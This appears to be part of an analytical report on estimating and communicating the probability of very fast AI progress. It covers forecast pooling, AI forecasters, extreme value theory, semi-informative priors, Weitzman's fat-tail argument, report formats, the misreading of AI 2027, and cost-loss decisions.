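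The right way to pool forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has a different model of the world and one of them is roughly correct, the linear pool is the correct calculation, as it is for a mixture of models. When one forecaster gives very fast progress a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, they usually disagree in this way, about whether AI will speed up its own development. If the forecasters share the same evidence and broadly the same model, and differ because of random errors in judging the odds, averaging log odds is more sensible.

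Neither rule is right when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then learns something different that raises her forecast to 20%. Each one's odds have gone from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the two findings are independent, someone who knew both would multiply 1/9 by 2.25 twice to get odds of 0.56, or 36%, but any average of the two forecasts is 20%. This is one reason a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasters tends to be underconfident. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting for that underconfidence when they caution that their pooled distribution may not be the most accurate. Experts on AI mostly read the same papers, though, so multiplying their evidence as if it were independent would usually overshoot.

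### Averaging dates

A panel's forecasts can be pooled, like those of several models, by averaging either the probabilities at each date or the dates at each probability. For example, suppose two forecasters, Fay and Gus, both use a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5, but Fay's median is 4 years and Gus's is 16.

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
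| Fay | 2.1 years | 4 years | 7.6 years | 8.3% |
| Gus | 8.4 years | 16 years | 30.4 years | 0.002% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.6 years | 8 years | 24.4 years | 4.1% |
| Average of dates | 5.3 years | 10 years | 19.0 years | 0.06% |

Averaging the dates produces a forecaster with a median halfway between the two and no more doubt, relative to that median, than either of them has alone. The disagreement between them has vanished. Averaging the probabilities keeps it, and gives a chance of arrival within two years that is more than 60 times as large. (Averaging the logarithms of the dates gives 0.3%, so the scale matters here too.)

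This holds for many distributions besides lognormal ones, because the standard deviation of averaged quantiles is never larger than the average of the individual standard deviations. If within-forecaster uncertainty makes up 49% of the total variance, as it does across the LEAP questions, averaging quantiles would give a distribution at most 70% as wide as the pooled one, and the loss would be worst in the tails.

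Averaging dates makes sense when Fay and Gus accept the same trend and differ only because each has misjudged its starting point. Their errors then partly cancel, and averaging their probabilities would give a needlessly wide distribution. Disagreements about a fast tail are seldom like this. Fay may expect AI to automate research soon while Gus expects it to hit a bottleneck, and neither believes in a mechanism that would make ten years the natural answer. Averaging probabilities is the safer default, and its extra width also helps offset individual intervals that are too narrow. Publishing the individual forecasts is better still, because readers can then see whether a pooled 4% means that everyone said 4% or that half said 8% and the other half said 0%.

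### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2025, AI systems have become cheap competitors to human panels. They now forecast nearly as well as good human forecasters on ordinary questions, which resolve within weeks or months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, in which an AI system from the company Preseen finished third, behind two humans. The essay extrapolates that in July 2026 the best AI systems score about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top professionals score 36.

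In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its criticism of the comparison's date is fair. *The copier line* finds that no entrant reliably beats a simple copying baseline on the benchmark's market questions after correcting for 527 simultaneous tests. The AI system Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

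A forecasting system tested on past questions may find the answers online. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a system that had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 questions that were still open, but that was too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

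Scores like these would barely change if a system's probabilities for rare events were badly wrong. If a system gives 1% instead of 5% to events that happen 5% of the time, its average Brier score on those events worsens by only 0.0016, about half the gap between 0.108 and 0.111. So a system could match superforecasters on ordinary questions while giving rare events a fifth of their true probability.

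The evidence on other kinds of question is thinner and less encouraging. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers in the field expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute's researchers say that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't produce a useful conditional forecast either, because the system raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what would follow from the assumption.

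Even human forecasters have a short track record on distant questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to borders. The study deliberately covered things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly, and no AI system has a comparable forecasting record. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests the forecasts are consistent, but nobody will know for years whether any of them was right.

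AI systems can still help with elicitation, because they can answer more questions than a human panel would have the patience for. An analyst can ask them the same question in percentages and in odds, at twenty thresholds and under hundreds of conditions, and check the answers for contradictions. Pooling their forecasts is less useful than pooling those of independent forecasters, since the systems learn from similar data and search the same web pages. If the errors of ten equally accurate systems have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by 18%, compared with 90% for ten independent forecasters.

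## Estimating a tail that has no historical sample

Models, expert panels and AI systems can all produce a tail probability for transformative AI, but none of these forecasts is based on a past case. Methods from fields that have records of extreme events show how much those records contribute to an estimate, and what someone forecasting AI progress has to assume without them.

### Growth-at-risk

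Growth-at-risk is the growth rate that an economy has only a small chance, usually 5%, of falling below over the next quarter or year. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016; final version 2019) estimated it for the United States from data going back to 1973. Its two predictors were current GDP growth and a Federal Reserve index that combines 105 measures of financial activity and rises when financial conditions tighten.

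Adrian and colleagues used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen quantile instead of the average. For the 5% quantile, an outcome below the line counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it, so the best-fitting line has about 5% of outcomes below it. They found that the low quantiles of growth drop when financial conditions tighten, while the high quantiles barely move. To get a full probability distribution, they fitted a skewed t-distribution, a bell curve with adjustable tails and lopsidedness, to the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

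They then tested the method on past data. Starting with data up to the end of 1992, they forecast growth one quarter and one year ahead, then added a quarter of data and repeated this until the end of 2015. The quantiles were nearly identical to those estimated from the full sample, even though the early forecasts had no data from the 2007–09 financial crisis. The first forecast used 80 quarters, of which only about four should lie below a 5% quantile. The test used revised GDP figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

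Beyond the 5% quantile, the estimate depends more on the assumed curve. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, proved that the straight quantile lines and the skewed t-distribution are consistent only if the tail is equally thick in calm and crisis. They let its thickness vary with conditions and estimated it from the most extreme outcomes alone. Across 488 quarterly forecasts of US growth from 1895 to 2016, a correct 90% interval should miss about 49 outcomes. The new method's interval missed 48, and the old method's missed 27. Because these were year-ahead forecasts made every quarter, they overlap, so the 48 misses are weaker evidence than 48 independent ones would be.

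### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory extends a tail beyond the worst case on record. The analyst chooses a high threshold, keeps only the outcomes that pass it, and measures by how much each one does. For most familiar distributions, these excesses come close to following the generalised Pareto law if the threshold is high enough:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a power law, and a negative ξ caps the excess at σ/|ξ|. The table uses σ = 1.

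| ξ | Chance that an excess is above 2 | Chance that an excess is above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.8% | 0 |
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 9.1% |

Raising ξ from 0 to 0.5 less than doubles the chance of an excess above 2, but multiplies the chance of one above 10 by about 600. A forecast far beyond the threshold therefore needs a good estimate of ξ, which takes many exceedances. With k exceedances, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. The most extreme tenth of the long US growth record contains about 50 quarters on each side. If ξ is estimated at 0.25 from 50 exceedances, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.60. Even if σ were known exactly, the chance of an excess above 10 would range from practically zero to 3.9% across that interval. With 500 exceedances, the range would be 0.2% to 1.4%.

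The exceedances must also come from a stable process. The proofs in the 2025 paper by Adrian and colleagues assume this, although US growth was far more volatile before 1945 than after. The paper's intervals still narrowed after the war, as they should have, while the older method's stayed about as wide as before.

A sample contains little information about a rare second process, however good the fit. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) discusses a distribution that mixes one curve, with weight 1 − ε, and a heavier-tailed curve, with weight ε. Far enough out, the second curve determines the whole tail. But if ε times the number of observations is small, the data cannot distinguish the mixture from the first curve alone. With 100 observations and an ε of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none comes from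 the second curve. The analyst has to assume that the tail continues as the theory predicts. In an AI forecast, a feedback model with a small weight plays the role of the heavier-tailed curve.

### Testing AI progress against the conditions

The obvious sample for AI is METR's series of time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis covered 26 systems, so the most extreme tenth would be two or three systems. With three exceedances and a ξ of 0.25, the standard error of the estimate of ξ would be about 0.7, too large to rule out any value in the table. The formula for that error isn't reliable with so few exceedances. Testing the same systems every month would add measurements but not independent extremes.

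The process doesn't look stable either, because the trend has probably sped up and AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. Growth-at-risk accounts for changing conditions with a financial index that has risen and fallen many times since 1973, so the data show how growth behaved each time. AI's contribution to AI research has mostly risen, and it was not high in any earlier period. Extreme value theory is therefore no better than a straight-line projection at anticipating a break in the trend.

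Even a good estimate for the time horizon would only give the chance of an unusually large jump in METR's measure. For the arrival date itself, the fast tail has a hard limit, because a future milestone cannot arrive before today. With that limit, the generalised Pareto law becomes

P(arrival within t) = P(arrival within u) × (t/u)^a,

for any t shorter than the threshold u, where a is 1/|ξ|. Take a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of arrival within four years. If a is 1, her chance of arrival within one year is 2.5%. If a is 3, it is 0.16%. Estimating a would take a collection of early arrivals, and there are none.

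### What zero events can show

A record with no events still limits how likely the event can have been. If the chance of arrival is p every year, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p that makes this 5%, or

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten years with no events, the upper bound on the rate is 26% a year. After the 70 years since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research, it is 4.2%. The bound rules out only rates high enough to make a record with no events surprising. It is not an estimate of the rate, and a rate of zero would fit the record perfectly.

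To get an estimate, a forecaster needs a starting belief about p, the probability that the event happens in a given year. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens within the next m years is m/(n + 1 + m).

| Years without the event | 95% upper bound, per year | Laplace, next year | Laplace, next two years | Laplace, next ten years |
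|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 15% | 48% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 12% |

The method gives transformative AI a 48% or a 12% chance of arriving in the next decade, depending on when the forecaster starts counting the years without it. One reason to start in 2016 is that earlier systems had far too little computing power to have a chance, but this implies that p rises with computing power, and the method assumes that p is constant.

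### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) used Laplace's rule as the starting point for a more careful estimate. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Applied to the years from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high because a researcher using the rule in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

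He therefore replaced Laplace's starting belief with a family of them, each set by four inputs:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the first attempt succeeds.
- **Virtual successes:** a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- **Start time:** when serious attempts began.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in computing power.

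If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 when each trial is a calendar year. The next table applies his formula as of 2026, with 70 failed years and one virtual success.

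| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI reduced Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, but reduced the lowest estimate only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. A forecaster who was very doubtful in 1956 should therefore have changed her estimate very little. Davidson concluded that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. Within his framework, someone who gives a very low probability now must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

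The definition of a trial also matters. Using central values for the first-trial probability, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when he used growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% when he used growth in computing power. Research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so the next 16 years would contain more trials than earlier periods of the same length. His overall estimate combined the three definitions with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He set the weights by intuition, and the estimate came to 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% under other inputs he found plausible.

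The framework leaves out everything known about how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. In 2026 AI systems complete software tasks lasting many hours and assist with AI research, which is a reason to go above these figures. The framework also spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials, so it cannot express a belief that AGI will probably arrive in one particular 20-year period. It is useful as a starting point before looking at the evidence, which is how Davidson presented it.

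### Choosing the reference class

Davidson set the first-trial probability partly by asking how often projects succeed in groups of comparable cases, called reference classes. One of his classes was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Another was technologies that transform work and society. He acknowledged that choosing the classes and relating them to AGI takes highly subjective judgement. Plausible values of the first-trial probability change the ten-year chance about sixfold, so the choice of reference class largely determines the estimate, as data do in growth-at-risk.

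A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the framework, noted that the same prior should then apply to other technologies in those classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. That is a good test of the prior, though two technologies with the same prior can end up with very different forecasts once a forecaster adds evidence about each. A harsher comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the same work, doubted that a "first trial" is definite enough to have a probability and called the approach useless. The first trial is an artificial idea, but its probability has a more natural meaning. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 years of starting, and people can at least argue about whether that was a reasonable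 expectation in 1956.

Other reference classes come from the history of technology and growth. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has collected cases in which a technology jumped far ahead of its previous trend. To turn these cases into a rate, a forecaster needs to know how many years of ordinary progress the collection covers. Ten jumps among 40 technologies, each followed for a century, would be one per 400 years of observation, or about 2.5% per decade for a single technology. If researchers picked technologies because they had heard of a jump, the true rate is lower. A jump in one measure of AI also might not transform the economy.

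The economist David Roodman fitted a model with feedback and random shocks to estimates of world output over thousands of years. History at this scale is closer to the definition of transformative AI because it includes the industrial revolution, but it contains only two comparable events, farming and industry, in roughly 12,000 years. That is a 0.17% chance per decade. If world output doubled about 16 times over the same period, the chance is one in eight per doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so the chance per decade is 5.6%. Counting doublings instead of years makes the estimate more than 30 times higher.

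Forecasters should ask which features of a reference class ought to affect the probability, rather than average over every class anyone can think of, because the list of classes is arbitrary. Counting doublings of the economy makes sense if larger economies produce new ideas faster, and a forecaster can look for evidence of that. She should also publish the result for each class she took seriously, since an average would hide that the results differ by a factor of 30.

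### Why few data make fat tails

A forecaster with a short record usually has to estimate its spread as well as its centre. If she treats the estimated spread as exact, she will understate the tail, because the true spread might be larger than her estimate, which would make extreme outcomes far more likely.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a quantity that follows a normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation. Each possible standard deviation gives a different bell curve. Averaging those curves, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data, produces a Student t-distribution, whose tails follow a power law. With less data, this distribution has fewer degrees of freedom and thicker tails.

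| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 4 standard units |
|---|---|
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.13% |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | 0.02% |
| Normal, spread known | 0.003% |

The ratio between the two tail probabilities grows quickly further out. The probability of exceeding 8 units is 0.07% under the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and less than one in a trillion under the normal.

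The line through six record-holding AI systems has this problem. Fitting two parameters to six systems leaves four degrees of freedom. The scatter around the line was 0.66 doublings, so a system four times that far above it would be about 2.6 doublings ahead, with a time horizon six times as long as expected. If 0.66 were the true spread, about one system in 30,000 would be that far ahead. Allowing for uncertainty in the spread makes it one in 124, before counting any error in the line itself. But this correction does not account for a feedback loop that changes the process.

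Uncertainty about feedback can also produce a fat tail. If doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C without feedback, and each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, the total warming is 1.2/(1 − g). Weitzman used an estimate that greenhouse gases released by warming soils and similar sources would add 0.067 to g. If g was 0.83 before, this raises the total from 7°C to 11.5°C, and if g was 0.88, from 10°C to 22.6°C. The same arithmetic applies if each gain in AI research brings a further gain of g. The total is twice the original gain if g is 0.5, 1.25 times if g is 0.2, and five times if g is 0.8. Raising g changes the total more than lowering it by the same amount, so a bell curve for g gives a long tail toward fast progress.

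### The dismal theorem

Weitzman then asked how much people should pay to protect themselves against such a tail. In his model, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer. If their consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is today, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a 90% fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much.

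The value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption depends on the average of C^(−η) across possible futures, where C is future consumption and η measures risk aversion. If Y is the logarithm of C, then C^(−η) equals e^(−ηY). When Y is normal with a known spread, the probability of a terrible future falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises, so the average is finite. When the spread is unknown, Y has a t-distribution. As Y falls, the tail of that distribution thins only as a power of Y while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. People should then give up any amount today to secure one unit in the future. No finite amount of data makes the average finite. This result is the core of Weitzman's dismal theorem, which he extended to a broad class of distributions and attitudes to risk.

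To avoid recommending infinite spending, he put a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, similar to the value economists place on a statistical life. The conclusion depends heavily on that limit. With η at 2, a one-in-a-million chance of consumption falling to 1% of today's level adds 0.01 to the average. If consumption could fall to 0.01% of today's level, the same chance adds 100.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also argued that the theorem would make society spend almost everything on removing tiny risks of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, which people plainly don't want to do. Weitzman answered him in March 2009 in *Reactions to the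 Nordhaus Critique*. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular formal details.

Nordhaus's objection is convincing against the infinite expected loss but doesn't affect the t-distribution, because the fatter tail follows from uncertainty about the spread, regardless of how consumption is valued. An AI forecaster can therefore use Weitzman's argument for the t-distribution without accepting his argument for an infinite loss. The latter is still a warning to anyone who multiplies a tail probability by a very large loss, because the result may depend mainly on where they cut off the tail.

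### One probability, a range or none

Without a historical sample, forecasters disagree about whether to report a probability at all. Some give one number as a degree of belief. Others give a range, known as an imprecise probability, because they think the evidence doesn't justify anything narrower. A third group treats the question as one of deep uncertainty, where no probability is well enough supported to use.

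The argument for giving a single number is that people have to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents a $50 million loss if AI reaches a milestone within two years. A buyer who cares about the average result should buy it if the chance is above 2%, so a forecast of "between 0.5% and 5%" doesn't settle her decision. If she thinks the two ends are equally likely to be right, the chance is their average, 2.75%, and she should buy it. Weitzman similarly called his own climate probabilities unbelievably crude but used them anyway, because leaving them out would have treated the extremes as impossible.

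The same probability can represent very different states of knowledge. Two forecasters might both give a 3% chance per year, one with a single virtual success in Davidson's formula and the other with 100. After 33 years without the event, the first would give 1.5% and the second almost 3%. A single number also hides the choices that produced it. First-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 give 0.9% to 5.6% for the next decade, and the record gives no reason to prefer either end. Defenders of ranges say that averaging these estimates would require weights that are just as unsupported. But choosing the ends of the range also takes judgement. If a forecaster allows every first-trial probability up to 1/2, seventy years of failure leave her with a range from zero to 1.4% for next year, and the lower end will stay at zero however many more failures follow.

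Davidson gave a central estimate of 8%, a range of 1% to 18%, and the inputs behind each figure. This approach seems best for the fast tail of AI progress, because a buyer can use the central estimate and a reader who disagrees about the inputs can see how much they matter.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should rely less on probabilities. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for those that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach works well when a preparation is cheap or useful in many futures, because its value then depends little on any one probability. It also avoids long arguments over whether a probability should be 1% or 3%.

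Planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, which is a judgement of probability even if nobody writes it down. The problem is harder when preparations compete for money. If a government can afford to prepare fully for either AI-run research within two years or a slower disruption of the job market, but not both, it can't choose between them just by knowing that each is plausible.

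## Reporting the tail and deciding on it

Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know the chance that AI will reach a given milestone before the safeguard is ready. Many forecasts give only a median or a single year, which isn't enough to work out that chance. A usable report defines the milestone, says who will judge whether it has been reached, states the forecast's conditions, and gives several quantiles, including the 5% or 10% quantile. It also gives the chance that the milestone never arrives and, because plans have deadlines, the chance that it arrives by the end of each of the next few years. Readers need to see which numbers come from data, which come from judgement, and how much the early probabilities change under other assumptions.

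All of this fits on a page. The specimen below is illustrative, and its numbers are fictional.

### Specimen: forecast of AI-run research, 1 January 2027

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI company has systems that could do all its AI research without human researchers, at least as fast as its staff and systems together did in 2026 |
| Judge | Majority vote of 15 named researchers; the date is the first day the company ran such a system, not the day of the vote |
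| Condition | No halt to the training of leading AI systems lasts more than six months (85% likely) |
| Quantiles | 5%: May 2028; 10%: January 2029; 25%: May 2031; 50%: mid-2036; 75%: mid-2046 |
| Chance by end of year | 2027: 3%; 2028: 9.5%; 2029: 16%; 2031: 28% |
| Never | 10%, meaning that the milestone is impossible or that people give up for good |
| Without the condition | 8.5% by the end of 2028, assuming 3% if there is a long halt |
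| Model | 60% on a steady trend (median wait 12 years, spread 0.7), 30% on research feedback (median 3 years, spread 0.8), 10% on never; both curves are lognormal |
| From data | The trend's growth rate and scatter |
| From judgement | The capability level the milestone requires, the three weights, the feedback model's dates, the effect of a halt |

| Changed assumption | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|
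| None | 9.5% |
| Steady trend's median wait is 20% shorter | 10% |
| Feedback gets 45% of the weight | 14% |
| Feedback's median wait is 5 years | 4% |
| Feedback gets 5% of the weight | 2% |
| Feedback gets 5% and its median wait is 5 years | 1% |

In each row that changes the weight on feedback, the steady trend takes up the difference and "never" stays at 10%.

Published forecasts often omit a table like the second one, although it is the most useful part for a reader who disagrees with the forecaster. The growth rate is supported by the best data, but changing it hardly affects the 2028 figure. The feedback model accounts for 97% of that figure, and its weight and dates are judgements. A reader who thinks feedback is unlikely can find a number close to her own view in the table without rebuilding the model.

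The forecaster could summarize this in one sentence as "about a one in ten chance by the end of 2028, and an even chance by 2036 or so". Giving an early date along with the median makes it harder to mistake either for a deadline.

### What different formats show and hide

A quantile table is easy to check and to compare with another forecast line by line, but it omits the part of the tail below its lowest quantile. If the specimen had given only the quantiles from 10% up, readers could not have seen that arrival in 2027 had a 3% chance. A list of dates also doesn't show that nearly all of the early probability comes from one disputed mechanism.

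Central banks often use fan charts, which plot a forecast against time and shade the range of likely values, which widens further into the future. The Bank of England introduced one for inflation in 1996. In recent versions the darkest band covers 30% of the probability at each date, and each pair of lighter bands adds another 30%, so the whole fan covers 90%. Readers can see at once how quickly uncertainty grows and whether it is skewed upwards or downwards. A fan chart for AI could put the time horizon on the vertical axis. If the fan left out 5% on each side, its top edge would reach a given horizon at the 5% quantile of that horizon's arrival date.

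The Bank of England's fan charts leave the remaining 10% of the probability, which includes the extreme outcomes, blank. Their smooth shading also makes a mixture of two mechanisms look like a single trend with a large error. In a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the charts because they told readers little that the Bank could not convey more directly. He suggested publishing alternative scenarios.

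The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. In 2021 the panel gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. A quantile table would not have shown this difference in confidence. Such differences matter a great deal for AI, because the evidence about the fast tail is much weaker than the evidence about the recent trend.

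The likelihood scale is too coarse for small probabilities, though, because "very unlikely" covers both 2% and 9%. Where the evidence is weakest, the panel may give no likelihood. For example, it wrote with low confidence that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. A coastal planner can learn from this that the outcome deserves attention, but not how much to spend preparing for it.

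The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is even less specific about the overall pace of AI progress. It describes slower progress, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030, without giving a probability for each. It does explain that progress could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. Experts who disagree about the odds can all agree that the three scenarios are plausible, but one reader could take "plausible" to mean 2% and another 40%.

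| Format | The specimen's fast tail in that format |
|---|---|
| Quantile table | 5% by May 2028, 10% by January 2029 |
| Fan chart | The top edge of the 90% fan reaches the milestone in May 2028 |
| Likelihood and confidence | Very unlikely by the end of 2028 (low confidence) |
| Unquantified range | Arrival within two years is plausible |

Only the quantile table and the fan chart give a buyer numbers to compare with the cost of a safeguard, but unlike the climate panel's format, they don't indicate when the evidence is weak. A report can do both by adding a confidence level to each number.

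### How readers misread *AI 2027*

The specimen forecast's most likely years are 2028 and 2029, at about 7% each, but its median is 2036. A journalist who asked for the most likely year would get an answer seven or eight years before the median. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues described a scenario that reached AGI in 2027, near their modal (most likely) year but before their medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of them, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many readers still took 2027 as the date the group expected. In November 2025, the group added a note near the top of the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year.

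Two months later, newspapers reported on the group's new AI Futures Model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several errors in such coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new median, or with a single run of the new model. They also attributed to Kokotajlo the default date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's inputs.

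| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo did move his forecast later, as the newspapers reported. His most likely year moved by about one year and his median by about two and a half. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median makes the shift look like three and a half years. He had already thought in April 2025 that AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027, so the change was not a retraction.

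Sarma and colleagues cite the group's clarification but still describe Kokotajlo as shifting "from ~2027 to ~2030". That is correct only if the shift is measured from January 2025, when his median was still 2027.

The AI Futures Project shares the blame. It admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and readers will remember a year in a title longer than one in a footnote. It had a reason to write about an early year, because people need to hear about a dangerous outcome that has a substantial chance of coming soon, even if it will probably come later. But it could have kept the scenario and put "our median is 2028 to 2031" beside the title.

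Since then the forecasts have moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November Lifland and colleagues published an update whose title ends with "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Anyone who read January's change as a retraction would now see a second one. A forecaster can prevent much of this misreading by printing the old and new values of the same statistic, for the same person and milestone, side by side in every update.

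### Why the mode, median and mean differ

A waiting time can't be shorter than zero, but it can be very long. Half of the probability lies between today and the median, and the other half is spread over all the years after it. Probability is therefore more concentrated before the median, and the mode, where the density peaks, falls there. As in Ben's forecast, a few very long waits pull the mean beyond the median.

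For a lognormal distribution with median m and spread s, the mode is m × exp(−s²) and the mean is m × exp(s²/2). The chance that transformative AI arrives by the mode is Φ(−s), which depends only on the spread.

| Spread | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 years | 6 years | 6.8 years | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2.2 years | 6 years | 9.9 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 years | 6 years | 18.5 years | 7% |

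Someone who becomes less certain but keeps the same median will report an earlier most likely year and a later mean, so she would look more alarmed in a headline based on the mode and more relaxed in one based on the mean. Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 also had a long tail of later dates. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of AGI by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

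Because of the skew, how large a revision looks also depends on which figure is reported. If Ben, whose median was 6 years with a spread of 1.0, decides that every wait should be 40% longer, his median moves by 2.4 years but his 10% quantile by only eight months. The probability he gives to arrival within two years nearly halves, from 13.6% to 7.6%. The AI Futures Project says that if progress looks slower, it may become less confident in its own forecasts, because its uncertainty then spreads over more years in the slow tail.

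Scenario writers who add up the most likely duration of each stage can end up describing an unusually fast path, even though every step looks typical. Suppose a path to some milestone has four independent stages, and the duration of each follows a gamma distribution with shape 2, a most likely value of six months and a mean of a year. The scenario then takes two years, but the median for the whole path is 3.8 years, and the chance of finishing within two is only 5%. This happens because a stage can finish at most six months faster than its most likely duration but can run over by years.

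Running a model once with every input at its median can be misleading for a different reason. Suppose a milestone needs both a large data centre and a new training method, and each has a median wait of four years. A single run with median inputs gives four years. But if the two waits are independent, the chance that both are over by then is one half times one half, or 25%. With a spread of 0.5 for each, the median wait for the milestone is 5.3 years.

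### From a probability to a decision

Under the cost-loss rule, a safeguard's break-even probability is its cost divided by the loss it averts. For example, if a safeguard costs $3 million and would avert a $100 million loss if the milestone arrives within two years, it is worth buying when the chance of that is above 3%.

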